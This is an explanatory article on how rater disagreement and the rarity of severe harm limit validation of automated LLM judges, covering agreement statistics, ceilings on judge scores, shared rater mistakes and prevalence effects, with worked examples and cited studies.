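# How rater disagreement and rare severe cases limit what an automated judge can be shown to get right

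## What it means for an automated judge to agree with people

An automated judge is a language model that labels or scores the outputs of an AI system in place of a human rater. Developers and researchers use judges because chatbots produce far more text than people can read. A judge might label a chatbot's replies as harmful, empathic or supportive, for example. Researchers check whether these labels are trustworthy by comparing them with human raters' labels for the same replies.

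Competent people disagree about harm, empathy and support, so an automated judge often has no single human answer to match, and even the best possible judge could not score perfectly. The cases that matter most are also rare. Replies that encourage suicide make up a tiny share of ordinary use, so a modest sample may contain none, and a judge could miss every such reply while agreeing with the raters on almost all replies.

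### One reply, three labels

In an invented case, a user tells a general-purpose chatbot late in the evening that the past months have worn them out and that they want everything to stop for a while. The chatbot answers warmly, suggests a shower, a short walk and an early night, and adds that a doctor or therapist can help if the feeling lasts. It does not ask whether the user has thought about suicide.

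Three clinicians label the reply on a scale of no harm, minor harm and severe harm. Anna chooses no harm, because nothing in the reply could injure the user and it points towards professional help. Ben chooses minor harm, because the advice is safe but so generic that the user may close the chat and not try again. Chloe chooses severe harm, because she hears possible suicidal thoughts in the wish for everything to stop and thinks a reply that doesn't ask about them is dangerous.

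Because Anna and Chloe disagree, it is unclear which label a judge should give this reply to be right. If it gives Anna's label, it contradicts Chloe, and if it gives the middle label, it contradicts both of them.

Real panels disagree in similar ways. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to mental health prompts after a shared 90-minute training session. In interviews afterwards, one described looking first for direct harm, another for whether the user would go on seeking help, and the third for cultural context. Clinicians' labels can also differ by more than one step. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports the validation of a safety test for chatbots. Of the 229 disagreements between clinicians, 27.5 percent were between "Best Practice" and "High Potential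 for Harm", the most common pairing.

### How researchers validate a judge

Researchers draw a sample of outputs, often stratified so that every topic or model appears. They write instructions (a codebook or rubric) that define each label. Human raters apply the instructions, ideally without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers combine those answers into one reference label per output. The judge then labels the same outputs, and a statistic summarises how closely its labels match the reference labels.

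Studies vary widely in how much human rating they use to check a judge. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) collected three ratings for each of 1,994 answers from question-answering systems and compared 54 language models with those ratings. Raters first had to reach 80 percent accuracy in a pilot phase. They could also see a known correct answer, which studies of how chatbots behave towards people usually lack. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, had one expert label 320 responses and another person label a subset. Their labels matched 77.5 percent of the time. Some published work does less checking than this. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) reviewed papers from eight leading journals that use language models as measuring instruments, and found validation "inconsistent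 and limited".

How researchers combine several human answers into one label determines what the judge has to match. Under a majority rule, the invented reply has no reference label because all three clinicians differ, so it drops out of the test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) lost 2 of its 478 items this way because it did not break ties, and it reported the number. If researchers instead average the labels, counting them as 0, 1 and 2, the reference label becomes minor harm, and a judge that agrees with Ben gets full marks. If they rely on a single rater, the reference label depends on which clinician they hired.

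A judge's agreement score can depend heavily on whether it is compared with any one expert or with the majority. One judge in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority of experts only 51 percent of the time. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, use the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating an aggregate of conflicting ratings as the one correct answer.

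A judge's score also needs a human score for comparison, and it is easy to make that comparison unfair. An average of several ratings is steadier than one person's rating, so a judge tested against the average has an easier target than two raters tested against each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with the average of three ratings better than the raters agreed among themselves, and attributes this to the smoothing effect of averaging. He et al. remove most of the advantage by holding out each rater in turn and scoring that person against the median of the others. On three software-engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies all scored below this human baseline overall.

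### Measures of agreement and error

A small example illustrates most of the statistics. Suppose raters have sorted 200 replies into 100 harmful and 100 harmless, and a judge labels the same 200.

| | Judge: harmful | Judge: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Reference label: harmless | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match: 80 plus 90, divided by 200, or 85 percent. Some of those matches would occur even if the judge labelled at random. Kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as

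κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The reference label is "harmful" for 50 percent of the replies and the judge's label is "harmful" for 45 percent. If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would be "harmful" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5 percent of replies and both "harmless" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 50 percent, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

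These figures resemble a real result in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where six people each labelled 30 model responses for whether they broke a given rule. They agreed with the judge 86.7 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, while pairs of people agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. A common convention calls a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when most items have the same label. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, raters agreed on 97.6 percent of one group of items but had a kappa of only 0.324.

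Four further measures describe the judge's errors and the mix of cases:

- **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags: 80 of 100, or 80 percent.
- **Specificity** is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful: 80 of 90, or 89 percent.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all replies that are harmful: 100 of 200, or 50 percent.

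Kappa cannot replace these measures. Another judge that misses 10 harmful replies and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones would also have 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.70, yet it would miss half as many harmful replies. For a crisis service, that difference could matter more than anything else in the table. Strictly speaking, all four measures depend on whether each reply is actually harmful. Researchers seldom know this, so they use the reference label instead. If a rater mislabels a reply and the judge labels it correctly, the judge is counted as wrong.

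Many rating tasks have more than two raters or more than two labels. Krippendorff's alpha handles both, as well as missing ratings. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. With squared distances, the two-step gap between Anna and Chloe counts four times as much as the one-step gap between Anna and Ben. Such weighting suits harm scales. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes the same distinction between adjacent errors, which typically reflect minor disputes over a boundary, and distant ones.

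For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. The rest comes from differences between raters and from random error. Across all their scales, Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.269 for a single psychiatrist, so only about 27 percent of the variance reflected differences between the replies. For the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, the ICC was 0.525.

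Ordinary correlation is a weaker test than any of these because it ignores a constant offset. In an example from Han and colleagues, a judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with the raters but a kappa of 0.45. Of their 54 models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, or better.

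### Why raters disagree

None of these statistics gives the reason for a disagreement. There are broadly three.

Some disagreements happen because a rater misread a sentence, forgot an instruction or clicked the wrong box, and would change the label on a second look.

Other disagreements come from missing or ambiguous information. The clinicians in the invented case do not know the user's age, history or whether anyone else is at home. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described having to picture the recipient of each reply, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The instructions can also leave gaps, such as whether an omission counts as harm.

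The remaining disagreements come from raters having different standards. Even if Anna and Chloe read the exchange twice and learned everything about the user, they could still disagree about whether a chatbot must ask about suicide.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw finer distinctions, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. They separate unclear instructions from items that lack the necessary information, and they add cases where the rater is the wrong kind of person for the task. They point out that these problems need different remedies. Training helps with slips and rewriting helps with unclear instructions, but neither helps much when a reply cannot be judged without facts that nobody recorded.

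In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a trained linguist assigned a main cause of disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets that raters had disagreed about when judging offensiveness. The linguist attributed 1,699 to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity, 360 to missing information and 12 to careless labelling. These causes were also open to dispute, since a second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets reached a kappa of 0.591 with the first.

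Twelve is probably an undercount of slips. The dataset's creators had already screened out poor raters, and an outsider can recognise a slip only when the label is plainly absurd. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites experiments on four language tasks in which raters gave inconsistent answers around 25 percent of the time. The direct way to separate slips from standards is to give raters the same items again some weeks later, since raters applying a standard should give the same answer again but usually won't repeat a slip. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

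Jafari and colleagues did not repeat their ratings either, but their scores give another kind of evidence, because the pattern is too regular to come from random slips. On a scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits, one psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the replies a 2 out of 5, explaining that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI earned a high mark. A colleague was content if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

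The cause of disagreement determines whether adding raters will help. Suppose each rater accidentally gives the wrong yes-or-no label on 10 percent of replies, independently of the others. Most of these errors cancel in a majority vote, which is wrong on 2.8 percent of replies with three raters and 0.9 percent with five.

Now suppose that no clinician makes a mistake, but 60 percent think a reply like the invented one must ask about suicide and 40 percent think it doesn't have to. A panel of three will call the reply harmful about 65 percent of the time, depending on who is on it. A panel of 101 will do so about 98 percent of the time. The larger panel's label is much steadier, but it shows only which view is more common. The other 40 percent are not mistaken, yet a judge that applied their standard perfectly would be marked wrong almost every time against the larger panel's label. The judge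 can be right or wrong about the reply only after someone decides which standard the label should follow.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability, meaning that the same procedure would give the same labels again. Validity is a separate property, meaning that the label captures what it is meant to capture. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. They argue that a judge's correlation with human ratings proves little if those ratings are not valid.

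Raters can easily agree on a label that doesn't measure what it is meant to measure. Suppose the instructions for the invented case defined a safe reply as one that contains a crisis-line number. Anna, Ben and Chloe would agree every time, a judge could match them perfectly, and kappa would be 1. But the label would record only whether the number was present, so a cruel reply that included it would count as safe. Shared assumptions can cause the same problem less visibly, because raters who all misread a concept in the same way still agree. Two language models with the same blind spot also agree, which is why *A Judge Should Know What Changed* rules out using a model to supply part of its reference standard.

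Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores made them more reliable, raising the ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, but no agreement statistic can show whether the average measures harm better. That would take outside evidence, such as whether people who received the low-scoring replies later fared worse. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues interviewed pointed out that such outcomes unfold over months or years, while a rater sees a single exchange. One of them said there is no objective test, like a blood test, for a good response.

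## Theory and simulation: how far disagreement among raters limits a judge's score

If a judge agrees with its raters on 85 percent of replies, the other 15 percent could be the judge's mistakes, the raters' mistakes, or replies on which competent people disagree. To interpret the score, researchers need to know the ceiling, which is the highest expected score any judge could achieve against those reference labels. The ceiling depends on why the raters disagree.

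### Independent slips

Suppose half of a set of replies are harmful and half are harmless, and each rater mislabels 10 percent of them, independently of the other raters. Two raters agree when both are right, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of replies. They also agree when both are wrong, since there are only two labels, and this happens on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of replies. In total they agree on 82 percent.

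A perfect judge agrees with a single rater whenever that rater is right, which is on 90 percent of replies. A majority of three such raters is wrong on 2.8 percent of replies (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), so the perfect judge agrees with it on 97.2 percent. The corresponding kappas are 0.64 between two raters, 0.80 between the judge and one rater, and 0.94 between the judge and the majority. If harmful replies were rare, the same error rates would produce much lower kappas.

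Human-human agreement is therefore not the ceiling. A comparison of two raters suffers from the slips of both, while a comparison of a perfect judge with one rater suffers only from the rater's. More generally, if a judge is right on a share *a* of yes-or-no items and the reference labels are right on a share *r*, and their errors are independent, they agree on

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

of the items. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time would agree with one of these raters on 86 percent of replies, which is more often than the raters agree with each other. A judge that scored exactly 82 percent would be right 90 percent of the time, like the raters themselves, but only if its errors really were independent of theirs.

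### Contested items

Now suppose that raters make no careless mistakes but have different standards. They all give the same label to 80 percent of replies. The other 20 percent are contested, with 60 percent of raters calling each reply harmful and 40 percent disagreeing.

If raters all agree on 80 percent of replies and split 60 to 40 on the rest, a judge that must give each reply one label does best by choosing the more common label. Its expected agreement with a randomly drawn rater is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92 percent. No judge can have a higher expected score, because agreement on the contested replies depends on which rater the researchers draw.

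Two randomly drawn raters agree on a contested reply 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, and on 90.4 percent of all replies. The judge scores 1.6 points higher, with no extra information, because it always sides with the larger group. A judge that always sided with the smaller group would still score 88 percent, so the overall score hardly changes with the standard the judge applies to the contested fifth of replies.

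In a larger panel, the more common view wins the vote more often, so the ceiling on a judge's score rises to 93 percent against the majority vote of three raters and 99.6 percent against that of 101. The majority vote of a small panel can depend heavily on who is on it. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, a study of prolonged seizures in brain recordings, individual experts caught from 12.5 to 100 percent of the cases that the expert majority had identified, and the majority vote changed with the choice of reviewers.

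Researchers cannot work out the ceiling from human-human agreement alone. The 90.4 percent agreement in this example could also come from raters who share a standard but mislabel about 5 percent of replies by mistake. A perfect judge would then agree with one rater on about 95 percent of replies, rather than 92 percent.

Judges score lower on items that people disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions they gave to 13 language models. They compared each model's labels with one person's and used the other two people's labels to identify contested texts. In the seven studies where the three people agreed most, the models matched the first person on about 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed, and on 66 percent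 of those where they disagreed. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge of chatbot replies also did better on items where the raters agreed more. All five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

Better instructions can raise the highest score a judge can reach. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the vague definitions for one study, agreement among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha. Several recent models then scored between 0.54 and 0.64 against the humans, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

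### Scores on a scale

For numerical ratings, the usual model treats each rating as *T* + *E*. *T* is the average score that all raters of this kind would give the item, and *E* is an error that is independent of *T* and of other raters' errors. Reliability, *R*, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from *T*. Two raters have *T* in common but not *E*, so their ratings correlate at *R*. A perfect judge would report *T* itself, and its correlation with one rater would be

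Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) × [Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)]) = √*R*.

If two raters correlate at 0.25, for example, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at 0.50. As with yes-or-no labels, this ceiling is higher than the agreement between the two raters.

Averaging the ratings of *k* raters leaves *T* unchanged and divides the error variance by *k*. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman-Brown formula:

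*R*ₖ = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*).

The ceiling on a judge's correlation with the average is the square root of that figure.

| Raters averaged | Reliability if one rater has 0.25 | Ceiling | Reliability if one rater has 0.50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The formula reproduces the figures in Jafari and colleagues' study, where the ICC was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. The ceiling on a judge's correlation with that average would be about 0.72. The ceiling could be somewhat higher if part of the disagreement came from one psychiatrist being consistently stricter, because correlation ignores constant differences.

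The formula assumes that every item has the same number of ratings and the same amount of disagreement, which is often untrue of real datasets. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) handles both problems by estimating the error variance of each item's average rating separately. To calculate the limit, it subtracts the mean of these error variances from the variance of the item averages, divides the result by the variance of the averages, and takes the square root. The method needs at least three ratings per item, and Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives the same kind of limit from the number of votes per item, and notes that a system close to the limit has little room to improve even if its correlation is well below 1.

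To check the estimate, Cumlin split the raters in half for each of four datasets on speech, films and music. If the method works, the square of the estimated ceiling should equal the correlation between the two halves. The two values matched to within 0.01 on three datasets and were 0.258 and 0.297 on the fourth.

Such a ceiling helps show how much of a low score comes from noisy ratings and how much from a weak judge. Cumlin tested an automatic measure of speech quality that had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings of recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling for those recordings was 0.70, compared with 0.95 for the whole dataset. Noisy ratings explained part of the low score, but the measure was still well below the ceiling.

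The "perfect" predictor in these calculations is perfect only at predicting what raters say on average. If all the raters make the same mistake, that mistake is part of *T*. Splitting the raters into halves won't reveal the mistake, because both halves make it.

### The claim that human agreement caps machine performance

Many researchers have nonetheless treated agreement between humans as the upper limit on a machine's score. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six language-processing papers that state this. None of the six cited evidence for it, and when they looked for some, neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature search service could find any.

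They found counterexamples in six papers, which reported a total of 20 systems that scored higher than human agreement on the same task. The median score of these systems was 0.836, compared with a median human agreement of 0.75. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and detecting lies in courtroom recordings, which people do only slightly better than chance.

Boguslav and Cohen searched specifically for systems that scored above human agreement, so their 20 cases don't show how common such systems are. Most of the comparisons set a system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, against human agreement, and F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the results are not due to chance, because human agreement and system performance were strongly correlated among the 20 systems (0.81). But selecting only systems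 that beat human agreement produces some correlation by itself, because where people agree at 0.9, every selected system must score above 0.9. Despite these weaknesses, one sound counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a system can never score above human agreement.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) avoided these complications by simulating the raters. Two simulated raters gave yes-or-no labels to items described by a single number. The higher the number, the more likely each rater was to say yes, and near zero their answers were close to coin tosses. Each rater labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learned from the combined labels. Both raters then labelled the same 100 test items. Over 100 repetitions, the model had an average F1 score of 0.67 against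 the raters, while the raters scored 0.58 against each other. The kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16, respectively.

The model scored higher because it always gave the more probable label, whereas each rater's label varied by chance. A perfect judge beats a second rater in the calculation with slips for the same reason.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the simulation harder and more realistic. They gave the raters different thresholds for saying yes, made their answers more consistent, let them use information the model lacked, and in some runs added randomness to the model's answers. They ran each of 54 combinations 400 times, and the model came out ahead in 46 combinations. In seven of the eight exceptions, the model's answers included some randomness. In the eighth, the raters were very consistent, shared a threshold and used the largest amount of hidden information tested.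 The model also came out ahead in the combination the researchers thought realistic, where the raters had a kappa of 0.61 and slightly different thresholds, and the model lacked some of their information.

Larger differences between the raters' thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each rater than the raters were to each other. Low human agreement was still a warning sign, since model scores tended to be lower when raters agreed less across the simulations in the first experiment.

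The simulations are less informative about how often a real language model would outscore the raters. The simulated model learned from labels given by the same raters who later tested it, while a judge often has only written instructions. The information hidden from the model also never had more than half the weight of the information it could see, and with enough hidden information the raters would have outscored the model. The simulated items had no correct labels apart from what the raters tended to say, so the model's lead is enough to disprove the cap but shows only that the model predicted the raters well.

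Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, argues for a weaker kind of cap. Foley simulated how well a human-like labeller would score on 343 web pages that people had labelled for controversy. In the most generous of six versions of the simulation, the typical score was 0.890 on a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. The best published system had reached 0.856. Foley concluded that researchers should distrust any further improvement on this dataset until they had collected more labels, because a system that beats a simulated human may only have learned noise.

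That caution makes sense for a small dataset that researchers have used repeatedly. But the simulated human picks at random from the labels that real people gave, so it repeats their mistakes. A judge that makes fewer of these mistakes could legitimately score higher than the simulated human.

Papers sometimes call agreement between experts a "ceiling" even when a system exceeds it. *GROND*, a study of an algorithm that reads brain recordings, reports that the algorithm's agreement with experts "matches or exceeds the expert–expert ceiling".

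### Bounds on accuracy without correct labels

Given some assumptions, agreement can be used to bound accuracy even when nobody knows the correct labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's.

Two raters always agree when both are right, so their agreement rate limits how accurate they can be. Assume that one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If each is right on a share *a* of items, both are right on at least *a*² of them, so *a* cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For raters who agree on 82 percent of items, the limit is 90.6 percent, just above their true accuracy of 90 percent in the example with slips. The version that Xu and colleagues prove also counts each rater's agreement with themselves, which raises the limit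 to 93.8 percent for three raters.

The model's agreement with the combined human label is a lower limit on its accuracy if, whenever the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. In the example, a perfect judge would have a lower limit of 97.2 percent, which is above the raters' upper limit. After an allowance for sampling error, the method would therefore certify the judge as more accurate than the average rater.

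Xu and colleagues tested the assumptions on 100 images for each of two tasks, in which ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape. The correct answers were known, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to existing language benchmarks. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated that the average rater's accuracy was at most 87.9 percent and the best model's was at least 91.9 percent, with over 99.9 percent confidence that the model was better. For classifying sentiment as positive or negative, the figures were 93.9 and 97.1 percent, but the confidence was only 62 percent because the test set was smaller. No model passed on a five-way version of the sentiment task.

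Colours and shapes are a mild test of the method, because crowd workers have little reason to share a misconception about which colour is most common. Judgements of harm leave more room for shared misconceptions. The method also assumes that every item has one correct label, so it cannot measure accuracy on contested items. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions on a small set of items with known answers.

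### Shared mistakes

The raters in the earlier example, who slip on 10 percent of replies, might also share a mistaken belief that a warm reply cannot be harmful. If 10 percent of the replies are warm but harmful, the raters would label all of these harmless except when they slip.

| | Two raters agree | Judge agrees with one rater | Judge agrees with majority of three | Judge's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
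| No shared mistake, perfect judge | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Shared mistake, judge copies it | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Shared mistake, perfect judge | 82% | 82% | 87.8% | 100% |

A judge that copies the raters' shared mistake gets exactly the scores that a perfect judge would get if there were no such mistake, so the two situations can't be distinguished by agreement alone. When the raters do share the mistake, the judge that copies it outscores the correct one by 8 points against a single rater and by more than 9 against the majority. With a very large panel the gap would be 10 points, because adding raters removes the effect of individual slips but not of the shared mistake.

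When raters share mistakes, the upper limit on their accuracy still holds, because shared mistakes only increase agreement and make the limit looser. The lower limit on the judge's accuracy no longer holds. The method would put the copying judge's accuracy at 97.2 percent or more, but the judge is right on 90 percent of replies.

Medical researchers face this problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects 50 of 100 patients with the disease and the new test detects 80. If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 40 of the 50 patients the reference test found, so its measured recall is 80 percent, which is correct. If they tend to miss the same patients, the new test could detect 48 of those 50, and its measured recall would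 be 96 percent.

Statistical corrections for an imperfect reference usually assume independent errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several of these corrections on simulated tests whose errors were related, and all performed poorly. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows that a classifier no better than chance can score relatively high against an imperfect reference.

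Raters and judges can also make the same mistakes because they see the same information. Dentists and an algorithm reading the same X-ray will all miss disease that it doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* argues that agreement with such readers can support a claim about visible signs on the image, but not about detecting the disease. Similarly, raters and judges who see the same short chat can all miss a danger that lies in something the user left out.

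Panels can also have their own conventions that reliability statistics won't reveal. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowd workers. Each crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the others, so the crowd workers were not answering at random. Both panels' averages were reliable enough to allow a ceiling of roughly 0.85 or more on the judge's correlation, so correcting for noise would not have revealed a problem with either panel.

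The experts' average predicted the crowd workers' ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one tested did not close the gap. A judge that had learned the crowd workers' habits could have scored far higher against them, but the workers' agreement with each other does not show that those habits track the quality of a summary. The experts' reliability also needs caution, because they saw one another's scores before their second round of rating, and their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds. They may have corrected slips, but they may also have moved towards a colleague's mistake, which would violate the Spearman-Brown formula's assumption that errors are independent.

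Adding a second language model is a poor way to detect shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges of different designs on seven public benchmarks. In the cases where one judge was most confident but contradicted the human label, other judges gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected if errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may be the raters' own, or may come from rating conventions that the instructions left out, but either way the judges' opinions were not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

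### Matching human agreement

A judge is commonly considered as good as a person if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, a study of eye scans, defines parity with experts this way. Han and colleagues call a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801.

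A judge as good as a rater, one with a dangerous blind spot, and one better than every rater can all pass such a test with the same score. In the example with slips, where two raters agree on 82 percent of replies, a judge that slips as often as they do also scores 82 percent. So does a judge that never slips but mislabels every reply of one kind, if that kind makes up 10 percent of the set (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If those are the replies that overlook a veiled mention of suicide, three raters voting together would catch 97.2 percent of them, while the judge would miss them all however many times it ran. If raters share a mistake on 10 percent of replies in addition to their slips, a perfect judge also scores 82 percent.

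*CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, found a blind spot of this kind. Its judges agreed with human raters at kappas of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement among the humans. But the judges rejected 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 percent of answers that raters had simply marked correct. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors.

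Beating human agreement does not prove that a judge is better than human raters either. A judge can do it by choosing the more common view on contested items, or by using a shortcut. One of the benchmarks in Rao and Callison-Burch contains answers to everyday questions, some written by ChatGPT and some by Reddit users. Individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters 55.4 percent of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answers matched the human labels 68.1 percent of the time. None of the judges was significantly more accurate than this rule.

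When human agreement is low, a judge can also match it more easily, but the match is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models give in to pressure from users, two people who labelled the same 30 items had a kappa of only 0.395. The judge's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469, and the researchers concluded that the errors came mainly from ambiguous items, not from a systematic failure of the judge. That is plausible, since most disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But careless raters and a judge with a modest systematic error could produce similar figures, and 30 items are too few to rule that out.

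Nakamura and colleagues conclude more broadly from their 14 studies that there is little empirical reason to prefer careful human labels to those of a capable model. Recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and both had trouble with the same texts. The researchers are right that a disagreement doesn't by itself show who is wrong, and the effect of their clearer instructions suggests that ambiguity caused much of the disagreement in at least one study. However, the same pattern would appear if models had learned people's mistaken conventions along with their sound ones. The three coders also had no training or practice round for these tasks, so the human standard was modest.

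Reviewing the items on which a judge and raters disagree can reveal the raters' errors, but not mistakes that both make. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 items on which language models had contradicted the human labels, and found that many of the apparent model errors were annotator errors. The researchers did not check the items on which models and annotators agreed, and could only speculate that shared mistakes were very rare. Finding such mistakes would require checking those items against evidence that neither the raters nor the judge had used.

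## Theory: what a score can show when the severe category is rare

Most scores that researchers report for a judge change with how rare severe harm is, even if the judge stays the same. When severe harm is rare, researchers also have few cases to test whether the judge catches it.

### One judge at four levels of prevalence

Suppose a judge only has to decide whether each reply is severely harmful. Its recall is 90 percent and its specificity is 95 percent. Suppose too that the reference labels are all correct. On 10,000 replies, its scores would be:

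| Prevalence | Severe replies | Severe replies flagged | Other replies flagged | Agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 92.5% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 94.8% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 95.0% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 500 | 95.0% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Precision falls as severe replies become rarer because the judge has more harmless replies to flag by mistake. Someone checking its flags would read between five and six false alarms for every severe reply at 1 percent prevalence, and about 55 at 0.1 percent.

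Kappa falls because chance agreement rises. At 1 percent prevalence, 99 percent of the reference labels and about 94 percent of the judge's labels are "not severe", so the two would agree on 93.3 percent of replies by chance. The judge's agreement of 95 percent is only 1.7 points higher, out of a possible 6.7, which gives a kappa of 0.25.

Percent agreement rises slightly as severe harm becomes rarer, and a useless judge can score higher on it than a useful one. At 1 percent prevalence, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with the reference labels on 99 percent of replies, 4 percentage points more than the judge in the table. It catches no severe cases, so its recall and kappa are both zero.

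Kappas are therefore not comparable between datasets with different prevalence. By the common convention, this judge's agreement is "substantial" at 5 percent prevalence and far below that at 1 percent. Researchers could raise its kappa from 0.25 to 0.85 just by filling half the test set with severe replies.

### Too few severe replies to measure recall

Researchers calculate recall from the severe replies alone, so it does not depend on prevalence if the reference labels are correct. But recall is hard to estimate from a random sample, which contains so few severe replies.

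At 1 percent prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 replies contains about 10 severe ones, though often as few as 6 or as many as 14. If the judge catches 9 of 10, its measured recall is 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 98 percent, so it could be missing anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent of severe replies. Even if it caught all 10, the lower bound would be 72 percent.

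The same sample contains about 990 other replies, enough to place the judge's specificity between about 93 and 96 percent. With a thousand labels, one can therefore measure false alarms quite precisely but learn little about missed cases.

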